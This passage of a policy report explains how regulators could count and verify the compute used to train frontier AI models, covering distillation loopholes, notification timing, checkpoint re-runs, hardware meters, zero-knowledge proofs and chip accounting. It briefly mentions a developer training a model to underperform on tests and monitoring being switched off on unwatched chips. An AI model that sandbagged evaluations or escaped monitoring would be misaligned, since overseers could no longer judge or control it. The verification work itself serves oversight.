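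The largest disagreement is about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher, although its rule on synthetic data seems to cover the compute used to generate private examples with the teacher. Casper and colleagues think that excluding the teacher's training creates a loophole. They point to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with reported direct development costs of under $6 million. Its developer had improved it by distilling from a more powerful model, DeepSeek-R1, and the reported figure did not include the cost of training R1.

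A narrow count of training compute can miss most of the compute used in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, learned by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, choosing each move took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP, while learning from it took 10^11. Counting only the learning step would miss more than 99% of the compute. Language models have been moving toward reinforcement learning, and the experts estimate that about 20% of DeepSeek-R1's compute went on training after the main run.

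The Commission reasons that abandoned runs improve a model only through the lessons people learn from them. That fits a failed experiment better than a developer that trains several versions and releases the best. Casper and colleagues would count all the versions. They would exempt safety work, so that developers have no reason to skimp on it, but only if an auditable justification shows that the work does not also make the model more capable. Erben and colleagues oppose such exemptions because effects on safety and capability are often hard to separate. Their objection seems strong, since companies would have every reason to describe borderline work as safety work.

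To see how much these choices matter, suppose Marlow used 9×10^24 FLOP for its final training run, 3×10^24 for abandoned runs, and 5×10^23 to generate private data with a teacher model that had taken 2×10^25 to train. Marlow could truthfully declare 9.5×10^24 FLOP by the Commission's method, just below the threshold, or 3.25×10^25 by Casper and colleagues' method, more than three times the threshold.

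A verifier using the hardware formula would see the chips running but not which of these activities they were running for. This is a good argument for the itemised accounts that Casper and colleagues want, in which a developer lists and justifies each estimate and exemption, much as companies do in financial reports. Erben and colleagues worry more about paperwork, and would excuse developers from tracking minor activities in detail if these add up to less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks.

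Casper and colleagues would not count toward a developer's total the compute used to make open models and datasets that it obtained free from others. They suggest counting anything the developer itself had released in, say, the previous six months, because otherwise it could publish a half-finished model and restart the count from zero.

For a firm that modifies Llama 3.1 405B, the European Commission's limit of a third of the original compute is about 1.3×10^25 FLOP. The firm could use 1.2×10^25 FLOP, more than the EU's 10^25 threshold for a whole new model, without reaching that limit. If it did not know the original figure and could not estimate it, the limit would drop to a third of the threshold, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. The Commission chose a relative limit to avoid penalising work on small models, but this also lets firms use a lot of compute to modify the largest models without reaching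 the limit. The Commission expects few firms to reach it at present.

### When a developer knows it will cross the threshold

The duty to notify begins when a developer knows that its model will cross the threshold, which can be well before it does. Erben and colleagues identify six points at which a developer could be said to know:

1. Infrastructure planning, 3 to 12 months before training, when the developer knows the most computing power it could have but little about how it will use it.
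2. Design of the model, 1 to 3 months before, when it has a rough parameter count and amount of data.
3. Scaling experiments, 2 to 6 weeks before, when small trial runs give it a better estimate.
4. Commitment of resources, up to two weeks before, when it has fixed the configuration and reserved the chips.
5. The start of training, when it can begin to measure actual use.
6. The end of training, usually 2 to 6 months later, when it knows the final figure.

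They favour the fourth point, because the developer is by then fairly certain and has not yet used most of the compute. The European Commission similarly expects developers to estimate the total before the main run starts and to notify the Commission if the estimate crosses the threshold. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring. The notification gives the figure to two significant digits, for example 2.3×10^25, along with the method. The 30% margin allows a true value anywhere from 1.6×10^25 to 3.0×10^25, so the figure is less precise than it looks.

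Continuous training makes the moment harder to identify, because some developers may keep updating a model for years without a distinct new run. The Commission treats all later work by the same developer as part of the same model's life, so the compute keeps adding up. If Marlow started at 9×10^24 FLOP and added 4×10^23 every month, it would cross the threshold in the third month without making a large decision. Erben and colleagues suggest that such a developer should notify when it commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

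### Is compute a good measure of risk?

A regulator might get the figure right and still learn little about how dangerous the model is. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do, and that small models often outperform larger ones. Erben and colleagues, in a reply to Hooker, report some evidence that supports her view. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. By fine-tuning on good synthetic data, researchers raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of its original training compute. This test is narrow, and small models still seem less flexible across subjects than large ones, but a regulator worried about biological weapons might be worried about a narrow skill too.

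Distillation weakens the link further, since the student model can inherit abilities that took far more compute to produce than its own total shows. Compute spent at inference also weakens it, because a developer can get better answers from the same weights by having the model work longer on each question, or try several solutions and keep the best. Erben and colleagues leave inference compute out of the threshold because it is used after the developer has handed the model on. That may be a reason not to attribute it to the developer, but it still adds capability.

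A larger model also does not always take more compute to train. Among the models listed in *UberWeb*, Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, took 1.7×10^24 FLOP, more than Trinity Large, which has fifty times as many total parameters. A regulator who ranked the two by compute would examine the smaller model first, which may or may not be the right order.

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these points but say that compute is only a first filter. In Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which shares its title with the later study, crossing a threshold leads to notification and closer examination, such as tests of the model. The results of that examination, not the compute figure, then help decide which safeguards are appropriate. The European Commission likewise calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capabilities. A developer whose model exceeds the Commission's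 threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is dangerous enough.

Past trends also support using compute as a filter. The compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to Erben and colleagues, and developers tended to use savings from better algorithms to train larger models rather than to cut spending. As long as they do, the largest training runs should include most frontier models. The experts would set the threshold to capture the 10 to 20 most advanced models and review it twice a year. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, and a regulator's limited staff is a reason to raise it. Their projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000, which is too wide a range for planning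 an inspection team.

Other filters also have problems. Test scores come late, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests. Cost is easier to grasp (10^25 FLOP corresponds to roughly $7 million), but chips get cheaper every year and people disagree about whether to include salaries or failed experiments. Casper and colleagues would apply the rules to any project that exceeds either a cost or a compute threshold. The rules could then cover both a project that spends heavily on human-written data and one that uses a lot of compute to generate cheap data by machine.

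The first-filter argument works well for models above the threshold, where a mistake leads only to an unnecessary review. It works less well for models below it, which may get no review at all. Erben and colleagues say that compute thresholds would stop working if developers kept the same base models and improved them mainly through later training that uses little compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025, but one of their examples shows how little compute such training can use. For Tülu 405B, a model built on Llama, one late stage of training took about 5×10^20 FLOP, around one eighty-thousandth of the total, and raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. That gain is small, but a larger one obtained the same way would not trigger a compute threshold either. In the EU, the Commission could still designate the improved model.

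## Proving how a model was trained without revealing the training

If Marlow's figure of 9×10^24 FLOP is a careful lie, the best evidence against it is the training data, code and weights. Marlow has good reason to withhold them, because anyone who copied them would have the model for free. The verifier therefore has to check a training run that it mostly cannot see.

A verifier could check a developer's account of a training run by repeating small parts of the run in a sealed-off computer room, installing devices that record what the chips did, or asking for a mathematical proof. So far, only repeating parts of the run has worked on complete training runs of language models, and those models were thousands of times smaller than the largest ones today.

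### Repeating parts of the run

At each small step of training, the old weights, the batch of data and the settings almost entirely determine the new weights. Anyone who has these can repeat a stretch of training and check whether it produces the weights the developer claims.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, built a test on this fact, partly to help people prove that they had trained a model that someone else claimed to own. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted the idea for governments that want to enforce rules on training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, then tried out a version on real models. Put together, the procedure looks like this:

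1. Before training, Marlow publishes commitments to its data, its settings and its starting weights.
2. During training, it regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and commits to each one.
3. The verifier picks some of the segments between checkpoints at random.
4. For each chosen segment, someone loads the checkpoint at the start and runs the training again on the declared data.
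5. The verifier compares the result with the checkpoint that Marlow saved at the end of the segment.

Repeating the whole training run would be simpler. But Choi and colleagues point out that a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

Regulators face a harder problem than the one Jia and colleagues tried to solve. A thief who claims someone else's model wants to avoid the cost of training it, so a test works if faking the records costs more than training would. But Marlow did train its model, knows the true history, and might be willing to pay twice the cost of training to hide it. Other researchers have since found ways to fool the original test. Shavit concluded that the available methods were rules of thumb without a proof of security, and Choi and colleagues say the same of their own.

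Their main improvement stops a developer from inventing a different history for a finished model. Training programs start from random weights and shuffle the data, and both depend on a number called a seed. Choi and colleagues would have the developer calculate the seed from the fingerprints of all the training data. If Marlow later changed a single letter in one document, the seed would change, and with it the starting weights and the order of the data. The checkpoints would no longer fit the story. (Marlow could still mix a random number of its own into the seed, so that it can run several experiments on the same data.)

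They also found a test that uses little compute and doesn't repeat any training. A language model does unusually well on text it has just seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. If Marlow claims that it trained on certain documents just before a checkpoint, the model at that checkpoint should do better on them than on comparable documents that Marlow held back. The verifier needs to test the model on only about 1% of the data. The new tests add about 1.3% to the compute used for training, which for Marlow would be some 81,000 chip-hours on top of 6.3 million. The verifier can run them on every segment and repeat the training only for segments that look suspicious.

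The low-compute test cannot find data that Marlow never declared, because the verifier doesn't know which documents to try. Choi and colleagues simulated this with GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, dividing its training into 18 segments and secretly adding 5% computer code to the data in one of them. The low-compute test did not detect the code, but the weights had changed suspiciously far in that segment, and repeating the segment's training exposed the difference. They concede that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape detection. The method is therefore better suited to checking Marlow's compute figure, where a lie must be large to be useful, than to checking a claim that the data contained nothing about dangerous pathogens.

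### How many segments to check

Suppose that a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier checks n of them at random. Each check misses with probability 1 − f, so the chance of finding at least one false segment is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the segments are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99^300). If only 0.1% are false, the chance falls to about 26%, and the verifier would need about 3,000 checks to reach 95%.

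The number of checks needed does not depend on the length of the run. Repeating 300 segments means redoing 0.3% of the training in a run of 100,000 segments, or 30% in a run of 1,000. Shorter segments therefore reduce the computation needed for checking, but they require more storage for checkpoints. One checkpoint of a model with 405 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 810 gigabytes, so 100,000 of them would fill 81 petabytes.

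A few random checks can expose a large lie, but only if the verifier can sample from all the training steps that took place. If Marlow really used 3×10^25 FLOP because it trained on more than three times the data it declared, about 70% of its steps used undeclared data, and four checks drawn from all its steps would find at least one of these with a probability of 99%. However, Marlow would offer the verifier only the steps it had declared.

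The formula also assumes that Marlow made its commitments before the draw and could not predict it, and that checking a false segment always detects the falsehood. If checking detected it only half the time, 300 checks would have about a 78% chance of finding at least one false segment when 1% of segments are false.

### Why an honest repeat gives a different result

Even if Marlow is honest, the repeated segment may not match its checkpoint exactly, because chips round their results. For example, a chip that keeps three significant digits might have to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it gets 100.4, rounds this to 100, and still has 100 after adding the other 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds this to 101.

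AI chips divide large sums among thousands of parallel calculations, and different types of chip divide them differently. Running the same training on two types of chip therefore produces slightly different weights, and the difference grows as training continues.

One remedy is to accept a rerun whose result is close enough to the declared weights. Choi and colleagues measure the distance between the two sets of weights and divide it by the distance the weights moved during the training segment. The verifier then has to choose a tolerance loose enough for honest developers to pass but strict enough to make forgery difficult.

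*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to remove the differences between chips' results. The developer computes with more digits than the model needs and rounds after each intermediate calculation, which erases most discrepancies. Occasionally a number lies so close to the rounding boundary that one chip rounds up and the other down. The developer logs its rounding decisions in such cases, and the auditor copies them. The method produced identical weights on three types of Nvidia chip, for an image-recognition model with 23 million parameters and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million.

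Identical weights have identical fingerprints, which makes disputes much easier to settle. The developer and the auditor each build a Merkle tree, combining the fingerprints of their checkpoints in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint represents the whole run. If their final fingerprints differ, they work back down the tree to the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With 100,000 checkpoints, this takes about 17 comparisons. A judge then repeats only one short segment of training to see who is right.

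However, the auditor has to repeat the entire run to build its own tree, which may be acceptable for a start-up's small model but not for Marlow's. The extra digits also slow training, and Srivastava and colleagues have not shown that the method works near the scale of a leading model.

### Where to repeat the training

Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier receives the data, code and weights and keeps them secret. Few developers would agree to hand these over, especially to a foreign government.

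Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides have examined and that has no network connection. Marlow would at first hand over only fingerprints of its files. Later, it would load the files into the cluster, which would check them against the fingerprints, rerun the chosen segments of training and report only whether they passed. The cluster could also run other agreed tests, for example on the finished model. The verifier would learn the results without seeing the files.

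The cluster must be able to reproduce Marlow's training closely, which is difficult if Marlow uses rare or proprietary chips. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could repeat a segment on its own machines and save checkpoints more often. The verifier would pick one of the shorter segments, and the two would repeat the process until the segment was short enough for the verifier to reproduce. No such trusted cluster seems to exist yet, and Baker and colleagues list building one as remaining work.

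### Devices that record what the chips did

Repetition starts from the developer's own records, so a verifier would like evidence that the developer does not control. Shavit proposes collecting it from the chips. At random moments, each chip's built-in software would briefly pause the work and store a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. Marlow would later have to produce a training history that leads to exactly those weights. But chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and nobody has a reliable way to distinguish that work from training on the chip. An owner with unlimited physical access can also defeat a chip's protections, so Shavit would have inspectors examine a sample of chips for damage.

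Network taps, which are devices that record the traffic between chips, could be easier to add to existing equipment. A large training run is spread over thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results. If Marlow declared one computation and ran another, the recorded traffic should not match the declaration. Another advantage, according to Baker and colleagues, is that both sides could inspect the taps and optimise them for security. However, researchers still need a way to establish from the traffic that a cluster ran the declared work and nothing else. The strongest versions would also require new hardware next to the chips.

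*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system, FlexHEG, that would go further by sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could count operations, record fingerprints of the data, and sign statements about this activity. The guarantee processors in a data centre could then combine their records into one claim, such as "this model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP", without revealing the exact figure. Trying to open the enclosure would erase the signing key and could also destroy the chip.

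A FlexHEG could enforce rules as well as check them. A government, a group of governments or the chip's owner could set it to block training above a certain limit, or to disable the chip if the owner failed to install an update every few months. This makes it much more powerful than a meter, and probably much harder for states to agree on. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source so that rival states can inspect it for hidden functions.

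Unlike the TEEs already built into some AI chips, FlexHEGs exist only as designs. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classifies both FlexHEGs and proofs of training as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. It cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to be in enough chips. A verifier would need other methods for the many chips already in use.

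### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. Your friend holds one in each hand, either swaps them or doesn't behind their back, and shows them again. You say whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and you would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, your friend can be confident that the balls differ, but still doesn't know which one is red.

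Cryptographers can do something similar for computations. They turn each calculation into equations that have a solution only if the computer did the calculation correctly. The developer then produces a short proof that it knows a solution, without revealing the solution itself. Marlow could in principle prove that it had trained its model with less than 10^25 FLOP on the data it committed to, without showing the verifier the data or the weights.

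Producing such proofs takes an enormous amount of computing. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that needed 22 minutes to prove the training of a modest image-recognition model on a single batch of 16 inputs. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 preprint by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, reviews the systems built for language models. The fastest takes up to 15 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model processed one input correctly. For a whole training run, the preprint quotes an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proofs would multiply the cost by about 500,000. At that rate, proving a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion.

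Rounding is a problem here too. The usual proof systems use exact arithmetic, where the order in which numbers are added doesn't change the result. Engineers therefore convert the model to exact numbers first, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one the chips carried out. That may be good enough for a single answer, but a verifier of training wants to know what the chips did.

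### The June 2026 design

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that both obstacles come from how earlier systems worked, and that a different design could avoid them. Nobody has built their system, so almost all the figures are estimates.

Before training, the developer would publish one fingerprint:

h = H(H(specification) ‖ R(dataset) ‖ R(starting weights))

H is a hash function, and R is the final fingerprint of a Merkle tree. The specification describes a complete training step, including the model's architecture, and stays private. With a Merkle tree, the developer can later reveal one item and show that it belonged to the original set, using only about 30 further fingerprints for a set of a billion items.

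A large language model processes text in successive layers (Llama 3.1 405B has 126). At every step of training, the developer would publish fingerprints of six intermediate results per layer. Network taps owned by the auditor would also fingerprint the traffic between machines. Without the taps, the developer could publish a consistent set of fingerprints for a computation that never took place.

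The auditor would then challenge the developer by picking a step, a part of the calculation and some random entries in the result. The developer repeats that step on its own machines and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the entries match the published fingerprints and follow correctly from the inputs. If the result travelled over the network, it must also match the tap's record. Components in the proof system reproduce the chip's rounding, so the proof covers the arithmetic the chip actually did.

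The same sampling formula applies to entries within a calculation. If an error affects 1% of all the entries, the chance of missing it when checking 4,605 at random is about 10^−20. Most of the saving over the earlier estimate comes from proving only samples of the calculation.

For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, with a budget of $100 million, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest this mix of challenges:

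| What the developer must prove | Estimated time on 1,024 chips | Estimated cost of one proof | Number of proofs | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, in one direction | 1.8 minutes | $60 | 500 | $30,000 |
| Six layers in a row | 11 minutes | $360 | 100 | $36,000 |
| A complete training step | 7 hours | $14,000 | 10 | $140,000 |

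The total cost of $326,000 is about a third of a percent of the budget. If a regulator wanted to check only training compute, the cost might be far lower, between $15,000 and $25,000. Marlow would commit in advance to a maximum number of operations. Each proof would include a running total of operations and fail if that total exceeded the maximum.

The proofs are only a small part of the estimated overhead of 2 to 10%, or $2–10 million. Most of it comes from forcing the chips to add numbers in a fixed order so that the developer can reproduce its results exactly. Fixed-order addition is the only large item that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured. It slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight chips by 1.6% with short texts and 8.2% with longer ones.

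A training run on thousands of chips may lose more speed than estimated. Developers usually split each layer of a very large model among the chips in one server, which then have to exchange data. Existing methods of making that exchange exactly repeatable reduce its speed by at least 64%. The estimate leaves out this slowdown on the assumption that engineers can write better software for the exchange.

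Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months (mid-2029). They think special verification chips would take six to ten years. Their forecast depends on progress on thirteen open problems, which concern proof efficiency, exact repeatability, the taps, other kinds of training, and software to translate a developer's code into the private specification.

Three of the problems matter most. Engineers need a faster repeatable version of attention, the part of the model that relates words to each other. They also need a stable way to match the bytes on a network cable to the numbers in the model. The riskiest problem is the backward calculation, which works out how to adjust the weights. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a complete language model using the arithmetic that chips use. The first target is a model with a million parameters,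 about 1/400,000 the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and failure would mean redesigning the system. Three years looks optimistic because so much depends on an experiment that nobody has done.

Ordinary hardware faults also complicate the audit. In a run of this size, chips silently produce between 100 and 1,000 wrong results, and a single one looks just like tampering. The auditor would need a statistical test to tell faults from cheating.

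The design also leaves out much of how developers now train their best models. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, such as Trinity Large, because these decide during training which of their parameters to use for each token. It also omits reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training material. Choi and colleagues' method has the same gap, since a developer cannot commit in advance to data that does not exist yet. Nor does the design cover runs spread over several data centres, and its taps cannot record traffic between chips inside the same server. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues regard these as extensions to add later. Until then, even a working system could verify only the first stage of training for some models, and it would not reveal a separate run that the developer never declared.

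### Assurance and secrecy

A developer usually has to reveal more to provide more assurance. If Marlow states only a total, it reveals almost nothing, so the verifier learns little. If it shares checkpoints and data, the verifier can repeat the run, but a leak would expose its model. Repeating the run on a trusted cluster that releases only the results reduces that risk, provided neither side has secretly altered the machines.

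Zero-knowledge proofs come closest to avoiding the trade-off. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, an auditor could infer the model's number of layers and approximate size, but not the rest of its architecture. The raw traffic between Marlow's machines would still pass through the auditor's taps, so Marlow would have to trust that the taps send out only fingerprints. The auditor could instead rely on signed software in Marlow's own network equipment, which would be easier to introduce but weaker against a skilled attacker. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that verification without restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power in the verifier.

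Overhead and intrusiveness also affect whether anyone agrees to the checks. Shavit thinks developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one. He adds that the strictest measures in the history of arms control may have made compliance less likely. He recommends starting with less precise checks that add little overhead and keeping those that add more in reserve.

Arms control treaties differ widely in how much verification they require. Under the START treaties, Russia let American inspectors check its missiles at random in return for assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for declarations and routine inspections. It also lets a member demand a special inspection of another member, though according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, none has ever done so. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force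 since 1975 with no verification system.

For AI training, governments would have to decide how large a violation may go unnoticed, and how often. By the sampling formula, 300 checks leave a 5% chance of missing a run in which 1% of the segments are false. It is a political choice whether 5% is low enough, and what Marlow should have to reveal to lower it to 1%.

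## Showing that no large training run was left out

The methods for checking a declared run would not reveal a second run that Marlow never mentioned. To rule out a large one, a verifier has to know about all the chips Marlow could have used and account for most of their hours. This is called compute accounting, and it works much like a cash audit. An auditor who knows how much money a firm received, and can explain nearly all of its spending, can say that no large sum is missing. A verifier can likewise show that any hidden run was smaller than a certain size, but not that Marlow hid none.

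### A budget for 100,000 chips

Suppose Marlow has 100,000 chips and the verifier wants to account for 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours. Each chip has a peak speed of 9.89×10^14 FLOP/s, like Nvidia's H100, and runs at 40% utilisation, so it sustains about 4×10^14. By the hardware formula, the whole fleet can perform:

100,000 × (4×10^14) × (7.8×10^6 seconds) ≈ 3.1×10^26 FLOP

Marlow's declared run of 9×10^24 FLOP takes up less than 3% of this. The verifier could confirm that run beyond doubt and still have 97% of the fleet's time to explain. Say that Marlow's records, once checked, give this picture:

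| Use of the chips | Share of chip-hours | FLOP possible in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 52% | 1.6×10^26 |
| Small experiments | 28% | 8.7×10^25 |
| The declared training run | 3% | 9×10^24 |
| Idle or under repair | 7% | 2.2×10^25 |
| Unexplained | 10% | 3.1×10^25 |

The unexplained tenth of the capacity is enough for a training run three times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The verifier would have to explain about 97% of the capacity to rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, and 68% to rule out one of 10^26, the American threshold.

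These percentages depend on the assumed speed. At 60% utilisation, the top of the usual range, the unexplained tenth could account for 4.6×10^25 FLOP, and 8-bit arithmetic could roughly double that. A cautious verifier would therefore assume a hidden run was efficient. However, spare hours scattered across 100,000 chips are hard to use for one large run, because the chips working on it have to exchange results constantly. Unexplained hours are therefore more worrying when they come from a single block of 10,000 chips than when the same number is spread across the fleet.

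Marlow also has to support its claim that some chips were idle, for example with electricity readings, because the idle 7% could have been enough for a training run above the EU threshold. Chips missing from the verifier's list are a worse problem. About 3,200 chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, so even a perfect account of the listed chips could still miss a run that large if the list were 4% short.

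### Finding the chips

No source gives a verifier a complete list, but several cover parts of it.

| Source | What it shows | Who must cooperate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records and chip registries | How many chips exist and who bought them | Chipmakers, resellers and owners | Who uses the chips, and for what |
| Cloud providers' bills and customer checks | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | Cloud providers | Chips that developers own themselves |
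| Detection of data centres from outside | Where large sites are and roughly how big | Nobody at the site | Tenants, workloads and small sites |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Chipmakers and data-centre operators | Who uses the chip, and for what |
| Whistleblowers | What a run was for and who ordered it | At least one insider | Whatever no insider reports |

A chip registry could start at the factory, because few companies make advanced AI chips. The maker would record each chip's serial number and first buyer, and later owners would report when they sold or scrapped it. Malaysia plans to collect some of this information. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

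Sales records name the buyer, who may be only an intermediary. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, cites Megaspeed, a company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and that American authorities are investigating. The newsletter argues that computing capacity already reaches Chinese firms through companies that look harmless on paper.

A cloud provider's bills show who is paying for the chips. They also give the verifier evidence that doesn't come from the developer, and a provider can hand them over without reading its customer's data. But a provider has little reason to ask awkward questions of a customer it depends on. DayOne, which runs two of the largest data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a single customer, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. A developer may also rent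 from several providers, each of which sees only its own part, so somebody would have to add up the bills.

Researchers can find large data centres without anyone's help, using satellite images and public records. Epoch AI, a research institute, lists such sites. By ChinaTalk's count, three data centres in Johor hold about 94% of the computing power that Epoch tracks at overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants. Even there, linking the sites to particular tenants is partly guesswork. Small sites are much harder to find. The 3,200 chips in the example would draw about 4.5 megawatts, including cooling, whereas Megaspeed was at one point due to rent 68 megawatts in Malaysia.

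National totals are even less certain. In April, ChinaTalk estimated that China rented more than a third of its computing power abroad. By November, using a new model, it had lowered its estimate to about a fifth. It calls such numbers illustrative.

Checking that a data centre is switched off is easier than checking what a running one is doing. In the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. With better tools for checking workloads, the data centres could run again.

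### Location checks

Timing a chip's replies to messages can help to prove where it is. In the simplest check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives two milliseconds after the message was sent is at most 200 kilometres away. Delays along the route can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. With several servers in different places, the verifier can narrow down the area.

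The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not always Johor from Singapore, just across the strait.

Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that customers install an open-source program that reads data about the chips in their servers and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia's two newest generations of chips can also sign a statement that they are genuine and that nobody has altered their configuration. The tool estimates the chips' location partly from communication delays, according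 to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use the tool. Nvidia gave no start date. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, a small number compared with the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent in large clusters abroad. Even when a chip is in the right place, a customer on another continent may be using it, so a verifier would still need the cloud provider's records.

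Whistleblowers can fill some of the remaining gaps, because an employee may know of a project that appears in no invoice. However, a verifier can't get a tip on demand and can't conclude anything from the absence of tips. Legal protection would at least make it less risky for employees to come forward.

Several imperfect sources of evidence can make a strong system if they fail for different reasons. If sales records, outside detection and insiders each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a hidden cluster, it would escape all three only one time in eight. In practice, the failures are probably related, since a small cluster is harder to see and fewer people know about it.

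### Compute allocation disclosures

A verifier can use a complete list of chips to work out how many chip-hours Marlow had, but not how Marlow used them. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), written for the research group AI Futures Project, proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers. Third-party auditors would verify the reports, ideally with government support. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could produce such a report.

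Lifland's larger aim is "pacing", or deliberately delaying the date at which AI systems reach a given level of ability. For instance, a company might limit AI research to 10% of its compute. Lifland argues that almost any pacing policy short of switching off the chips would need these disclosures, even one that never mentions compute. If a government had to approve large training runs, it would need to know that nobody was running an unapproved one. If it required companies to monitor their AI systems, it would need to know that they had not turned the monitoring off on chips nobody was watching. An audit would therefore have to check the declared uses of the chips and rule out undeclared uses, which again requires a good list of chips.

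Lifland also thinks that delaying training runs would achieve much less on its own. Researchers would keep finding better methods during the delay, and a burst of progress could follow once training resumed. Others could also steal the unused methods. A limit on research compute would slow this work too, but a regulator could enforce it only if it knew how much compute went to research. Lifland has medium confidence in these arguments.

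Dean and Larsen's procedure starts with a log in which the company would record the chip-hours, chip type and time for every piece of work on its chips. For research, the company would add the owner, the code, the datasets and any further jobs the work started. For a customer request, it would add the account, the model, the amount of text, and whether the exchange later feeds into training. It would also include the transcript, unless it has agreed not to keep the customer's data.

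The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and publish the conversion rates. It would sort the work into categories, partly by hand and partly with AI, and estimate how much of its capacity was idle. Dean and Larsen give this example of the result:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Research and development that improves capabilities | 64% |
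| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the exchanges later feed into training | 2% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

In this example, 66% of the compute helps make models more capable, counting the exchanges that feed into training. In a second example, for a company that is pacing, that share is only 20%, and 51% of the compute goes to serving customers.

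The first example is close to what is known about Anthropic, which spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). At most 27% of this went on serving paying customers, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% went on training, research and internal use. These are shares of cost, not chip-hours, and they don't separate research that improves capabilities from other research. Still, they show that a developer can publish a rough split in a document that carries legal liability.

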